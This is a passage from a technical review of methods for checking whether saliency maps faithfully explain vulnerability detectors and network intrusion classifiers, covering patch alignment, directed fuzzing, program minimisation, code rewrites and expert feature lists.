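| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
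| PrimeVul | LineVul | <0.01 | – | – | – | – |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The maximum is 1, so alignment is low in every case, including for the two detectors with an F1 above 0.9. Pintore and colleagues conclude that non-vulnerable lines drive most of the predictions, probably because the detectors learned spurious correlations.

One of their examples is a function that builds a file path. According to BigVul, the flaw is on line 14, where `strcpy` copies a string of any length into a buffer of limited size. CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly flagged the function, but its first-layer attention was highest on lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19. Line 18 calls `memcpy`, another copying function. `memcpy` occurs in 766 of Devign's vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36, so the researchers suggest that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability.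 These counts would be more persuasive alongside those for safe functions, because a word can be a shortcut only if it is more common in one class. Line 1 may rank high only because it is long.

### Other possible reasons for low alignment

The rule about missed functions can be ruled out as the main cause for the two best detectors. Precision cannot exceed 1, so a given F1 implies a minimum recall:

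$$\mathrm{recall} \ge \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

LineVul must have caught at least 83% of the vulnerable functions and CodeT5 at least 87%. Even if recall were that low, every shortened function had lost its marked line, and all the missed functions were complete, the average alignment for the remaining functions would be between 0.17 and 0.28. For CodeBERT trained on BigVul, though, recall could be as low as 25%, so the rule might greatly understate alignment. On PrimeVul, an F1 of 0.17 requires a recall of at least 9%, and the alignment of CodeBERT's maps is too close to zero for missed functions alone to explain it.

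A more serious concern is that the fuzzy Jaccard score can be low for a diffuse map even when the map gives the vulnerable line the top score. In the `strcpy` example, the numerator was 0.35 and the denominator 8.39, which gives 0.04. If line 14, the vulnerable line, had received the highest possible score, 1, and all other lines had kept theirs, the numerator would have been 1 and the denominator unchanged. The alignment would then have been 0.12, no better than the averages in the table.

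There is also no baseline for chance. A flat map scores the fraction of lines that are marked, which would be about 0.08 for a function in which the fix touched 7.8% of the code. The Devign results are another reason for caution. About 5.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.11. The three detectors trained on Devign have about the same F1, yet their alignment is similar to or higher than that of the best detectors.

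Errors in the explanation methods could also lower the alignment. In the journal version of the paper, Pintore and colleagues suggest using methods that have done well in tests with known answers, to help tell whether the detector or the map is at fault.

Despite these problems, their conclusion may well be right, and the errors in BigVul support it without a saliency map. If only 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable contain a vulnerability, as in Risse's sample, a detector that flags 83% of the labelled functions must be flagging many that contain none, and it cannot be relying on a vulnerable line in those. The argument is much weaker on Zhang and Chen's figures, under which about 80% of the labels could be correct. Duplicates can also lead to high accuracy. Ouchebara and Dupont found that after a random split of their own data, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-copy in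 the training set. A detector can recognise a near-copy from almost any of its lines.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could start with the functions that a detector flags correctly and whose marked lines are all in its input. The researcher would compare each map with a flat map and with one that ranks lines by length, and record whether a marked line comes first. This would remove the effects of the scoring. The next step would be to replace only the marked lines with their repaired versions and run the detector again. If the probability of "vulnerable" falls sharply, the detector relied on those lines, and a map that does not highlight them is wrong. If the probability hardly changes, the researcher would rewrite the lines that the map highlights, without changing what the program does. In the `strcpy` example, that could mean replacing the call to `memcpy` with an equivalent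 loop. A large fall would support Pintore and colleagues' interpretation. If neither edit had any effect, the detector might be using several redundant cues, and the researcher would have to change them together.

### Language models and missing checks

Larger language models can also generate text that identifies a vulnerable line, which researchers can compare with the patch. *X-LocVul* (2026) examines systems that generate the suspect code and then match it to the source. It tests whether the generated code differs from the source and whether restricting it to an existing line makes the location more accurate. A correct location is useful to a programmer, but it is a second output, and the model may have based its verdict on something else.

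*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) examines the internals of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, as it classifies 472 samples of C and C++ code. The most influential attention heads responded to signs of safe code, such as boundary checks, and the model classified code as vulnerable when these were absent. The supporting evidence is mixed. Disabling a detector of safe code should make more code look vulnerable, but switching off layer 11 reduced the detection of vulnerable code from 100% to 6%, so that layer presumably has another role.

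If some detectors work by detecting that a check is missing, they need not rely on any particular line of the vulnerable function. An image classifier may similarly respond to the absence of a marker in the corner of a photograph, but a missing check may have no definite place in the code. This problem would matter most for the third of fixes that only add lines. For these, researchers can insert the missing check to see whether the verdict changes, then test whether the saliency map of the repaired function gives that check a strong score against "vulnerable".

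## Source code: crashes, reduced programs and edited code as checks

A patch shows where a programmer chose to repair a flaw. Running the program can show where the flaw causes a failure, even when the patch only added lines. Researchers can also shorten or rewrite a program and see whether a detector's prediction changes. A compiler can check that the altered code is still a valid program, a check that has no equivalent for altered photographs.

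### Aiming a fuzzer at the marked lines

A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs and records the ones that make it crash. A directed fuzzer also takes a list of target lines and favours inputs that bring execution closer to them. Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, use the lines that a saliency map marks as targets:

1. Run the detector on a function and compute a saliency map for its prediction.
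2. Select the ten lines with the highest scores.
3. Compile the program so that illegal memory accesses cause a crash, and run the directed fuzzer AFLGo towards the selected lines for an hour.
4. Replay each crashing input in a debugger that pauses whenever execution reaches a selected line.
5. Repeat the experiment five times, because fuzzing is random, and average the results.

They calculate three measures. The first is the rate at which the fuzzer finds crashes:

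$$M_1 = \frac{\text{distinct crashes and hangs}}{\text{distinct execution paths}}$$

They divide by the number of paths because randomly chosen lines lead the fuzzer through many parts of the program, where it may find crashes unrelated to the flaw. $M_2$ is the average share of marked lines that the program executes before a crash. $M_3$ is the average distance from those lines to the crash, defined as the number of statements executed in between but reported in seconds. A good map has high $M_1$ and $M_2$ and low $M_3$. The measures complement each other. For example, the opening lines of a program run before every crash, so marking them gives a good $M_2$ but a poor $M_3$.

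Ganz and colleagues measure what they call veracity, which is how well the marked lines correspond to the task. It is a kind of plausibility, with crashes replacing the annotator. The check therefore tests the detector and the explanation method together, and either could cause a bad result.

### An overflow in libxml2

Their main example is CVE-2016-1834, a flaw in libxml2, a library for reading XML files. The affected function appends one string to another. It calls a helper that counts the characters of the existing string, adding 1 to an integer on line 6 and returning the total on line 8. If the string has more than about two billion characters, the integer overflows and becomes negative. Line 23 stores this length, line 26 therefore reserves too little memory, and line 31 copies text past the end of that memory and crashes. The fix only adds a check for a negative length, so comparing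 the two versions would leave no line to mark in the flawed one.

The detector ReVeal flags this code as vulnerable. GNNExplainer attributes this to line 26, Grad-CAM to lines 23 and 32, and SmoothGrad to lines 6 and 8. Ganz and colleagues argue that fuzzing would favour GNNExplainer, because line 26 runs shortly before the crash. Line 32 comes after the crash and never runs.

A removal test favours SmoothGrad instead. ReVeal stops flagging the code when lines 6 and 8 are removed, but still flags it when line 26 is removed. Ganz and colleagues consider this result misleading. But SmoothGrad's map is the more faithful one if ReVeal's output changed because the removed lines were evidence for its prediction, and not because the shortened code was unlike its training data. The map is also more plausible than its distance from the crash suggests, because the overflow happens on line 6 and $M_3$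 favours lines near the damage over lines near the cause.

The example is also partly hypothetical. CVE-2016-1834 is not among the seven known vulnerabilities with reported reproduction times, and a fuzzer is unlikely to build a string of two billion characters in an hour.

### What the crashes showed

The experiments used old versions of libxml2, Libming (a library for Flash files) and Giflib (for GIF images), none of which was in the training data. They applied four explanation methods to the graph-based detectors Devign and ReVeal. For LineVul and VulDeeLocator, they used the detectors' own attention-based line scores. The random baseline chose lines from functions known to contain a flaw.

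| Source of the marked lines | Lines executed before a crash ($M_2$) | Distance to the crash in seconds ($M_3$) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.3% | 0.097 |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 |

Every method beat the random baseline, but not by much. Of ten lines GNNExplainer marked, about 1.5 were on the way to a crash, compared with 0.8 of ten random lines. Ganz (2023) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning* that many explanation techniques reveal irrelevant information, but these results show only that the information is irrelevant to the flaw.

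Ganz and colleagues also conclude that methods designed for graph networks, here GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, highlight vulnerabilities best. The evidence comes mostly from GNNExplainer, since PGExplainer did worse than SmoothGrad on both measures in the table. For $M_1$, they compared how steeply the crash rate rose during the hour. A graph method came first in four of the six combinations of detector and program, but two of those wins were narrow (2.15 against 2.14, and 0.73 against 0.71). On libxml2 with ReVeal, GNNExplainer did slightly worse than random lines.

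When the fuzzer targeted the lines that SmoothGrad marked in its explanations of Devign, it reproduced six known vulnerabilities about two to five times as fast as AFL, an undirected fuzzer. It reproduced a seventh in three and a half hours, which AFL had not managed in 24 hours. There are no such times for a directed fuzzer aimed at random lines in the same functions, so some of the gain may come from knowing which function to attack.

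### Why removal tests rank the methods differently

On ReVeal, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad had the best descriptive accuracy, the removal score used in earlier security studies, but Grad-CAM came last among the explanation methods in the crash tests. Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) had found a similar disagreement between criteria in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*. They removed growing shares of the top-ranked nodes from each code graph and recorded how much worse the detector became. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for some of their twelve methods, where higher is better. CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and BGNN4VD is a detector for Java code.

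| Method | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Random nodes | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

No graph-specific method came first on any detector, but the scores are weak evidence for a general ranking. On ReVeal, choosing nodes at random scored better than every method except CAM. The tested version of Devign was only 56% accurate, so removing nodes could hardly lower its accuracy.

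The 2021 study nevertheless favoured graph-specific methods for another reason. On BGNN4VD, SmoothGrad had the best removal score but gave high importance only to connections that describe syntax. PGExplainer gave more importance to connections that describe how data moves through the program, which the researchers consider more meaningful for finding vulnerabilities. This supports calling PGExplainer's maps more faithful only if the detector has learned to use those connections.

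In 2023, Ganz and colleagues explained the conflict using a classifier that distinguishes boats from cars by detecting water. Removing the water makes the classifier worse, so a map that marks water gets a good removal score even though water is not part of a boat. Such a map is faithful to the classifier, but they count its good score against removal tests because these tests use the model to judge its own explanation. The two rankings can differ whenever a detector relies on something other than the flaw. A programmer looking for the flaw should prefer the crash ranking, while an auditor looking for shortcuts needs a removal or editing test, preferably one that keeps the code realistic.

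A smaller experiment from 2021 helps separate the explanation method's behaviour from the detector's. Many maps gave high scores to the root node, which stands for the whole function. Removing the root nodes lowered accuracy by 8% on BGNN4VD and 5% on ReVeal, but did not lower it on Devign. The researchers infer that the explanation methods gave those nodes more weight than the detectors did.

### What a fuzzer cannot check

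If the fuzzer never reaches the code a map marks, the experiment can't show whether the map is right. The code may be unreachable in principle, or an hour may be too short to find an input that reaches it. Some flaws also cause no crash, such as one that gives a user access to another user's files. A crash may also come from a different flaw near the marked line. Ganz and colleagues expect this to be rare and recommend reviewing samples by hand when fuzzing finds too little.

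A crash is still strong evidence because it can be observed without an annotator, but the lack of a crash is much weaker evidence. $M_2$ and $M_3$ are averages over the crashes that the fuzzer found, so they measure how well the maps work for flaws that are easy to trigger.

### Shortening a function while the verdict holds

In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), Suneja, Zheng and colleagues test vulnerability detectors without a saliency map. They take functions a detector has correctly flagged as vulnerable and shorten them by delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the part of an input that causes a failure. The procedure tries deleting large pieces of the function first, then smaller ones. It keeps a deletion only if the remaining code compiles and the detector still classifies it as vulnerable. When it cannot delete any other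 single token under these conditions, it stops, and the researchers check whether the original vulnerability is still there.

Consider this function:

`void f(int a) { int i = 10; int buf[10]; a + 3; buf[i] = 1; }`

The array has positions 0 to 9, so writing to position 10 is a flaw. Cutting the function in half leaves code that does not compile, but deleting `a + 3;` leaves a valid program with the same flaw. If the procedure then deletes the array and every use of it, and the detector still classifies the code as vulnerable, the flaw was not necessary for that classification.

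Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. Signal-aware recall (SAR) counts a flagged function only if its shortened version still contains the vulnerability. The share of correct detections that survive without it is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{SAR}}{\mathrm{recall}}$$

*Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) describes such cases as widespread, even among detectors with high accuracy. In its example, a detector with an F1 of 0.97 still flagged a shortened function that no longer contained the flaw.

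This share may understate the problem, because a shortened program can keep the flaw even if the detector did not rely on it. The code might not compile without the flaw, or the search might have happened to delete other tokens first.

In another respect, it may exaggerate the problem. The search tries many versions of a function and keeps only those that the detector flags, so it tends to find the detector's mistakes on short, odd programs. The detector may have flagged the full function because of the flaw and the fragment because of something else. When evidence is redundant, as in the function max, either part may be enough. Repairing only the flaw in the full function would test more directly whether the original verdict depended on it.

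In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) applied the same idea to several kinds of code model and found that the models often relied heavily on a few syntactic features. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) argues that delta debugging creates many invalid and unnatural programs because it ignores the language's grammar. Suneja and colleagues avoid invalid programs by compiling each candidate before running the detector on it, but a program that compiles can still look nothing like code that people write.

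In a follow-up experiment, Suneja and colleagues added shortened programs to the training data, labelled by whether the flaw was still there. This raised signal awareness by a factor of up to 4.8. Presenting the original training programs in order of complexity raised it by up to 32%. They interpret these gains as evidence that the detectors learned to use more relevant code. That is probably part of the explanation, but training on shortened programs also made short fragments familiar. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from unfamiliar inputs, and testing the new detectors on repaired full-length functions would help to show how many.

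### Changing the layout and the names

Saliency maps can suggest which shortcuts to test. Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio (2022) use explanations systematically instead of examining one example at a time in *Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery*. For CodeBERT trained on the Devign dataset, they concluded that spurious correlations consistently steered the model's decisions. Combining many maps can average out random errors, but not the explanation method's systematic errors, such as a preference for root nodes. Editing the code provides evidence that does not depend on the maps.

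*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of evidence on a function from the programming language PHP. LineVul correctly flagged the function, but gave the highest attention to a line that creates a small matrix. The flaw is a few lines below, where the code converts a variable without checking its type. The tokens with the most attention, `float`, `{{` and `}}`, occur together in 198 vulnerable training functions and 67 safe ones. The dataset contains about 13 times as many safe functions as vulnerable ones, so the combination is roughly 40 times as common among the vulnerable ones.

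The researchers then rewrote the numbers in the matrix and changed some line breaks, and LineVul no longer flagged the function. This supports the view that LineVul relied on the matrix line and that the attention map was at least partly faithful. The edit was meant to be harmless, but it wrote zero as `0o0`, which C compilers did not accept at the time. LineVul's prediction may therefore have changed because this notation was absent from the C code in its training data.

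Their main experiment is more convincing because it includes ordinary edits. They considered coding style, control flow and naming as confounders, which are properties that vary with the label but do not make code vulnerable. They used a formatting tool to make the test functions follow the layout rules of Google, Mozilla and other projects. Other edits gave variables random names or added unnecessary statements. For BigVul, the table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing gives 50%.

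| Test code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | LineVul trained on uniform layout | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 93.1% | 83.6% | 63.6% |
| Google layout | 59.2% | 59.0% | 68.4% | 63.5% |
| Mozilla layout | 59.2% | 57.7% | 67.6% | 63.6% |
| Obfuscated | 53.6% | 52.1% | 57.3% | 50.5% |

Changing only the code's layout removed about four fifths of the advantage that CodeT5+ and LineVul had over guessing. ReVeal represents code as a graph that omits most of the layout, and its accuracy hardly changed.

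Imgrund and colleagues summarise the loss in one number. Let $M$ be the balanced accuracy of detector $f$, $k_a(X)$ the test code after edit $a$, and $P(a)$ a weight for how natural a language model finds the edited code. The confounding effect is

$$c = \frac{\sum_a P(a)\, M\big(f(k_a(X))\big) - M\big(f(X)\big)}{M\big(f(X)\big)}$$

A detector that ignores the edits has a value of zero. For CodeT5+ and LineVul, the table's underlying figures give about −37%.

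This experiment tests the detector itself and uses no saliency map. The new layouts are common in real projects, so unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation here than when lines are deleted. That explanation is harder to rule out for the obfuscated code, which contains random names and pointless statements. The researchers acknowledge that renaming can also remove useful evidence, because programmers choose names that describe what a variable does.

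The detectors may have learned to associate certain layouts with vulnerable code, or they may have memorised functions and failed to recognise near-copies in a new layout. Either explanation would support Pintore and colleagues' suspicion that highly accurate detectors trained on BigVul rely on something other than the vulnerable lines. Reliance on layout would also be a problem for line-level reference answers, because spaces and line breaks occur throughout a function and a faithful map might therefore spread its scores over nearly every line.

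### When the verdict changes but the map does not

Imgrund and colleagues also checked how often a vulnerable line received the highest score. For CodeT5+, this happened in 38.7% of functions in the original layout and in 40.9% to 44.8% after a change of layout, compared with an estimated 26% to 29% for random orderings. The line scores remained about as good even though the detector's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers suggest that CodeT5+ was using the correct code but classifying it wrongly.

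The attention scores may also have had little to do with the detectors' predictions. The researchers trained three versions of CodeT5+, on original code, on code with a uniform layout and on code already split into tokens. On the original test code, their accuracies were 94.6%, 83.2% and 59.5%, but all three ranked a vulnerable line first in 38.7% of functions. The scores came from the first layer, and training on different layouts had hardly affected them. This resembles a failed model randomisation test, where the map stays the same although the model's behaviour has changed. Equal success rates do not prove that the maps were identical, and part of the attention pattern could be useful to all three detectors. Still, first-layer attention does little to explain why one version succeeds where another fails.

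### Explanations that should survive a rewrite

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robin*, test explanation methods using edits that preserve a program's behaviour. In their opening example, a classifier recognises that a program compares two strings. Renaming the variables does not change the classifier's prediction, but when an earlier explanation method by Zou and colleagues lists the top five features for each version, only one feature appears in both lists.

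Robin trains a separate network to select ten important features of a program. Two further networks then try to predict the class, one from the selected features and the other from the rest. The selector learns to make the first succeed and the second fail, and to choose similar features before and after a rewrite:

$$\min_E \; \big( L_s - L_u + L_{\text{diff}} \big)$$

Here $E$ is the selector, $L_s$ and $L_u$ are the prediction errors from the selected and unselected features, and $L_{\text{diff}}$ measures how much the selection changes. The prediction networks are trained on incomplete programs, so inputs with missing features resemble their training data, which would not be true for the original classifier.

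Li and colleagues tested Robin on two classifiers, one that identifies which of 204 authors wrote a program and one that identifies which of 104 programming problems a program solves. In the table, stability is the average overlap between the features selected before and after a rewrite that leaves the predicted class unchanged. The other columns show how often the ten selected features alone lead to the original prediction. Each cell lists the authorship result first and the programming problem result second.

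| Method | Stability | Same prediction, original classifier | Same prediction, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.93 / 0.53 | 14% / 21% | 93% / 84% |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.37 / 0.39 | 33% / 19% | 70% / 32% |
| LIME | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.5% / 8% | 3% / 11% |
| Random features | 0.01 / 0.03 | 2% / 10% | 2% / 9% |

The gap between the last two columns makes Robin's faithfulness hard to judge. The original classifier may have failed because programs reduced to ten features are unlike those it was trained on. But the selector's choice of features may also have encoded the class, the problem that Puli and colleagues describe, and this could explain why the retrained network succeeded. Training the selector and the retrained network together can produce such a code. An evaluator trained on randomly chosen features, as in EVAL-X, would be a better check.

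A classifier can give the same answer for a different reason after a rewrite, so high stability does not prove faithfulness either. This matters especially for authorship, where coding style is legitimate evidence and the rewrites change it, so a faithful map may have to change too. Robin's stability also depended on the classifier's architecture. It fell from 0.93 to 0.33 when Li and colleagues replaced the authorship classifier's recurrent layers with simpler ones. The method by Zou and colleagues reached 0.31 on the modified classifier.

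The stability score is meant to test the explanation method, but the classifier can also affect it. Li and colleagues did not test Robin on a vulnerability detector, on graph-based classifiers or on pretrained models such as CodeBERT. For a detector like LineVul, whose prediction often changes with the code's layout, keeping only the rewrites that preserve the prediction would exclude many cases where a user most needs an explanation.

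## Network traffic: reference answers from protocol and attack knowledge

Security experts know how common attacks work, so they can predict which measurements of network traffic an attack should affect. These predictions can serve as reference answers, since network traffic has no patches or crashes that mark the evidence for a label. In a port scan, for example, an attacker tries many ports on a machine to find which services it runs. The resulting connections are short and carry almost no data, so an expert might list duration, packet count, bytes sent and the number of connection requests as the features that should matter.

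This list serves as the reference answer for every port scan in the dataset. If a saliency map's top five features include two of the four on the list, its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.5. The list is task ground truth, so a particular detector may rely on other features.

### Lists from public attack descriptions

Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, made such lists for CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of normal traffic and staged attacks in which each record summarises one flow. They used two knowledge bases run by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK catalogues attackers' techniques, and D3FEND catalogues defences against them. For each attack class, the researchers found the matching ATT&CK techniques, followed the links to D3FEND's detection methods and derived a list of features from the signs those methods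 detect. They added features based on ATT&CK's detection advice and real-world examples. The list for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with traffic, has ten features.

They trained three intrusion detectors on a balanced part of the dataset: a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a deep neural network, and a CNN-BiLSTM, which combines convolutional layers with layers that read a sequence in both directions. They explained the correctly classified attacks with SHAP and averaged the scores first within each attack class and then across classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one. Besides precision and recall, they report a score that combines the two:

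$$\mathrm{FAF1} = \frac{2\,|T_k \cap G|}{k + |G|}$$

The table gives precision and recall for the top $k$ features. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the expected recall of a random ranking if the detectors received all 78 features in the published flow records.

| $k$ | Random forest: precision / recall | Neural network: precision / recall | CNN-BiLSTM: precision / recall | Random ranking: recall |
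|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.21 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.11 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.51 |

On average, 1.5 of the neural network's top five features were on the expert list. The random forest's maps matched the lists no better than a random ranking until $k$ reached 40, which is more than half of the features.

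Alquliti and colleagues conclude that detectors with higher alignment give analysts more useful alerts. This may be true for an analyst looking for familiar signs of an attack. But the study did not test what the detectors rely on, so SHAP's maps of the random forest could be faithful despite their low scores.

The lists also need checking. Those for botnet traffic and infiltration contain no features, so calculating recall means dividing zero by zero, but the study reports it as zero. If the six attack classes it names are the only ones, these two zeros would limit average recall to 0.67, yet the CNN-BiLSTM reaches 0.82, so the averages must treat the two classes differently from the per-class results. Alquliti and colleagues suggest revising the lists with users' feedback when scores are low. An empty list clearly needs revision, but if evaluators adjust a list until it matches the maps,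 it can no longer test them.

A mismatch may also indicate a problem in the data. In *Leveraging Explainable AI Methods Towards Identifying Classification Issues on IDS Datasets*, Lanfer, Sylvester and colleagues (2023) found that SHAP explanations of a random forest trained on NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, differed substantially from domain expertise. They looked for the cause in the composition of the attack classes and found severe imbalances. Checking the classes was sensible, but the mismatch alone doesn't rule out an error in the SHAP explanations.

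Sometimes the data contain a cue that no expert would list. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) report that most benign flows in their network intrusion data have a minimum time-to-live value of 31, while attack flows often have higher values. They point out that higher values are not a general sign of an attack. A detector trained on these data could still rely on the difference.

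### Features named by security analysts

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues, 2025) took its reference answer from analysts who handle alerts every day. The security centre of Tallinn University of Technology runs Suricata, a program that raises an alert when traffic matches a known pattern. Few alerts deserve attention, so the researchers trained an LSTM to label groups of alerts "important" or "irrelevant". It labelled 3,985 of 4,000 test examples correctly.

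The analysts named five features that determine an alert's importance:

- the identifier of the pattern that triggered it
- how often that pattern matches per day
- how similar the alert group is to others in its cluster
- how common the pattern's identifier is in that cluster
- whether a clustering algorithm had marked the group as an outlier

Human experts had also labelled the alerts. If they used these five features for the labelling, an accurate model would probably use them too, and the list would be closer to model ground truth than one taken from general descriptions of attacks.

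The table compares four explanation methods on 2,000 alert groups. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the analysts' five features that appear in the map's top five. The second score is the correlation between the total saliency of random sets of features and the change in the model's output when baseline values replace those features. Monotonicity, the third, also measures whether features with larger saliency have larger effects on the output.

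| Method | Relevance rank accuracy | Correlation with removal effect | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.68 | 0.76 | 78% |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.42 | 60% |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.40 | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 74% |

With about 42 input features, a random ranking would have a relevance rank accuracy of about 0.12, so all four methods did much better than chance. The methods are also in the same order in the first two columns, which is encouraging because one score is based on the analysts' list and the other on the model. But with only four methods, two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24. The order is also different for monotonicity, with Integrated Gradients second and LIME last.

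Kalakoti and colleagues also report relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total saliency that falls on the five features. DeepLIFT has the highest mean, 0.78, but its standard deviation is 25.3, and a share between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. This probably happened because the saliency scores can be negative as well as positive. When positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the total is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce a very large ratio. We can therefore learn little about the methods from these means.

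### Masks learned over bytes

Expert lists suit flow statistics, which have names such as "duration". Classifiers that read raw bytes are harder to compare with expert knowledge. Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025), in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, developed a learned-mask method for them called Traffic-Explainer. The classifier turns each byte into a vector, and Traffic-Explainer multiplies that vector by a weight between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights $m_j$ to minimise

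$$\alpha_1 \max\Big(0, \sum_j m_j - B\Big) - \alpha_2 \log P(c \mid x \text{ masked with } m)$$

where $c$ is the class that the classifier originally predicted. The second term rewards a mask that preserves this prediction. The first penalises a mask whose total weight exceeds the budget $B$, because otherwise the best solution would be to keep everything.

Ponraj and colleagues evaluated the masks with removal scores. The table shows results for two public datasets of application traffic, one sent through virtual private networks (VPNs) and one through the anonymity network Tor. Each method selected 5% of the bytes. "Kept" is the percentage of predictions that stayed the same when the classifier received only those bytes, and "removed" is the percentage that changed when those bytes were removed.

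| Method | VPN: kept / removed | Tor: kept / removed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-Explainer | 97.5 / 82.8 | 92.0 / 86.8 |
| LIME | 94.9 / 69.4 | 68.4 / 68.4 |
| Gradient | 69.4 / 50.3 | 32.8 / 28.7 |
| SHAP | 33.8 / 0.0 | 9.5 / 0.0 |
| Random bytes | 35.7 / 4.5 | 14.4 / 3.5 |

The study's formula for "removed" counts the predictions that stay the same, but the figures make sense only as the percentage that change. Traffic-Explainer's lead on the "kept" score is unsurprising because its masks are trained to preserve the prediction. The "removed" score is more independent evidence, although the out-of-distribution objection applies to both scores. SHAP's results seem to reflect a fault in the setup, because they are identical for 1%, 5% and 10% of the bytes, and removing the bytes it selects never changes a prediction.

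It is also unclear whether the scores apply to positions or to byte values. The description of the method gives every position in the sequence its own weight, but the implementation details give a mask 257 entries, which matches the 256 possible byte values plus a padding symbol. If the scores apply to byte values, every byte with the value 6 would get the same score, whether it identifies TCP in a packet header or forms part of a packet's length. Nobody could then compare the map with a list of header fields. Selecting 5% of the values could also cover far more than 5% of the bytes, since some values, such as zero, are very common in headers.

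Ponraj and colleagues tested reliance more directly in another experiment. They trained classifiers to recognise whether traffic came from the United States, China or India, then swapped the 10% of bytes that Traffic-Explainer ranked highest between flows from different countries. The predictions often switched to the other country, even for classifiers that Traffic-Explainer had not used to choose the bytes. This is good evidence that the swapped bytes carry information about the country, but one would also need to swap random bytes to know how much the ranking contributed.

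The researchers say the altered packets remain valid because swapping 16-bit values leaves the checksums correct. A checksum depends on the sum of a packet's 16-bit values, so swapping two values within a packet leaves it correct, but swapping values between packets generally does not.

### Submarine cables and round-trip times

One of Traffic-Explainer's tasks has something closer to a known answer. A traceroute lists the routers, or hops, on the path to a destination, with the time a signal takes to reach each one and return. The researchers collected about 5,000 traceroutes and trained a classifier to predict which cable each used. Crossing an ocean adds a large delay, so they expected the hop where the time jumps to matter most.

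In their example maps, the highlighted hops coincide with the jumps, but the researchers judged this by eye and gave no score. They had also used jumps in the round-trip times to help assign the cable labels, so the expected answer was not independent of the training data.

Even a numerical score would have to account for redundancy. Suppose the times along a route are 3, 8, 12, 105, 107 and 110 milliseconds. The jump occurs at the fourth hop, but the fifth and sixth are also slow because their signals cross the same ocean. A classifier could recognise the cable from any of these three hops, so a faithful saliency map might highlight only the last. Subtracting the ocean's delay from the fourth hop onwards would show whether the classifier relies on that delay, but not which of the three hops it uses.

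### Records that break protocol rules

Knowledge of network protocols can also help test how an explanation method obtains its scores. If LIME changes features independently, it may create a flow whose average packet is longer than its longest packet. Such a record is impossible, so the objection that perturbed inputs are out of distribution is especially strong here.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, write down four kinds of rule:

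- **Permitted values.** A duration cannot be negative, and the protocol must be one of the allowed types.
- **Order.** The longest packet must be at least as long as the average packet, which must be at least as long as the shortest.
- **Protocol.** Fields for TCP flags must be zero in a flow that does not use TCP.
- **Calculated fields.** The range of packet lengths must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

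They prove a theorem about two models that return the same information for every record that obeys these rules. An explanation method that queries only such records, and makes the same random choices for both models, must give them the same map. If the method also queries records that break the rules, and what the models return for those records affects its result, the maps can differ even though the models behave identically on all permitted traffic.

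For example, two detectors might treat TCP flags in UDP flows differently. UDP has no such flags, so no real UDP flow would reveal the difference. LIME could still create a UDP record with TCP flags and produce different maps for the two detectors. Gradient maps could also differ, even if the detectors give equal outputs on all permitted records, because a gradient at zero flags measures how the output would change if the count rose above zero.

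The theorem removes one source of error but does not guarantee a correct map, because a method that returned the same map for every model would satisfy it.

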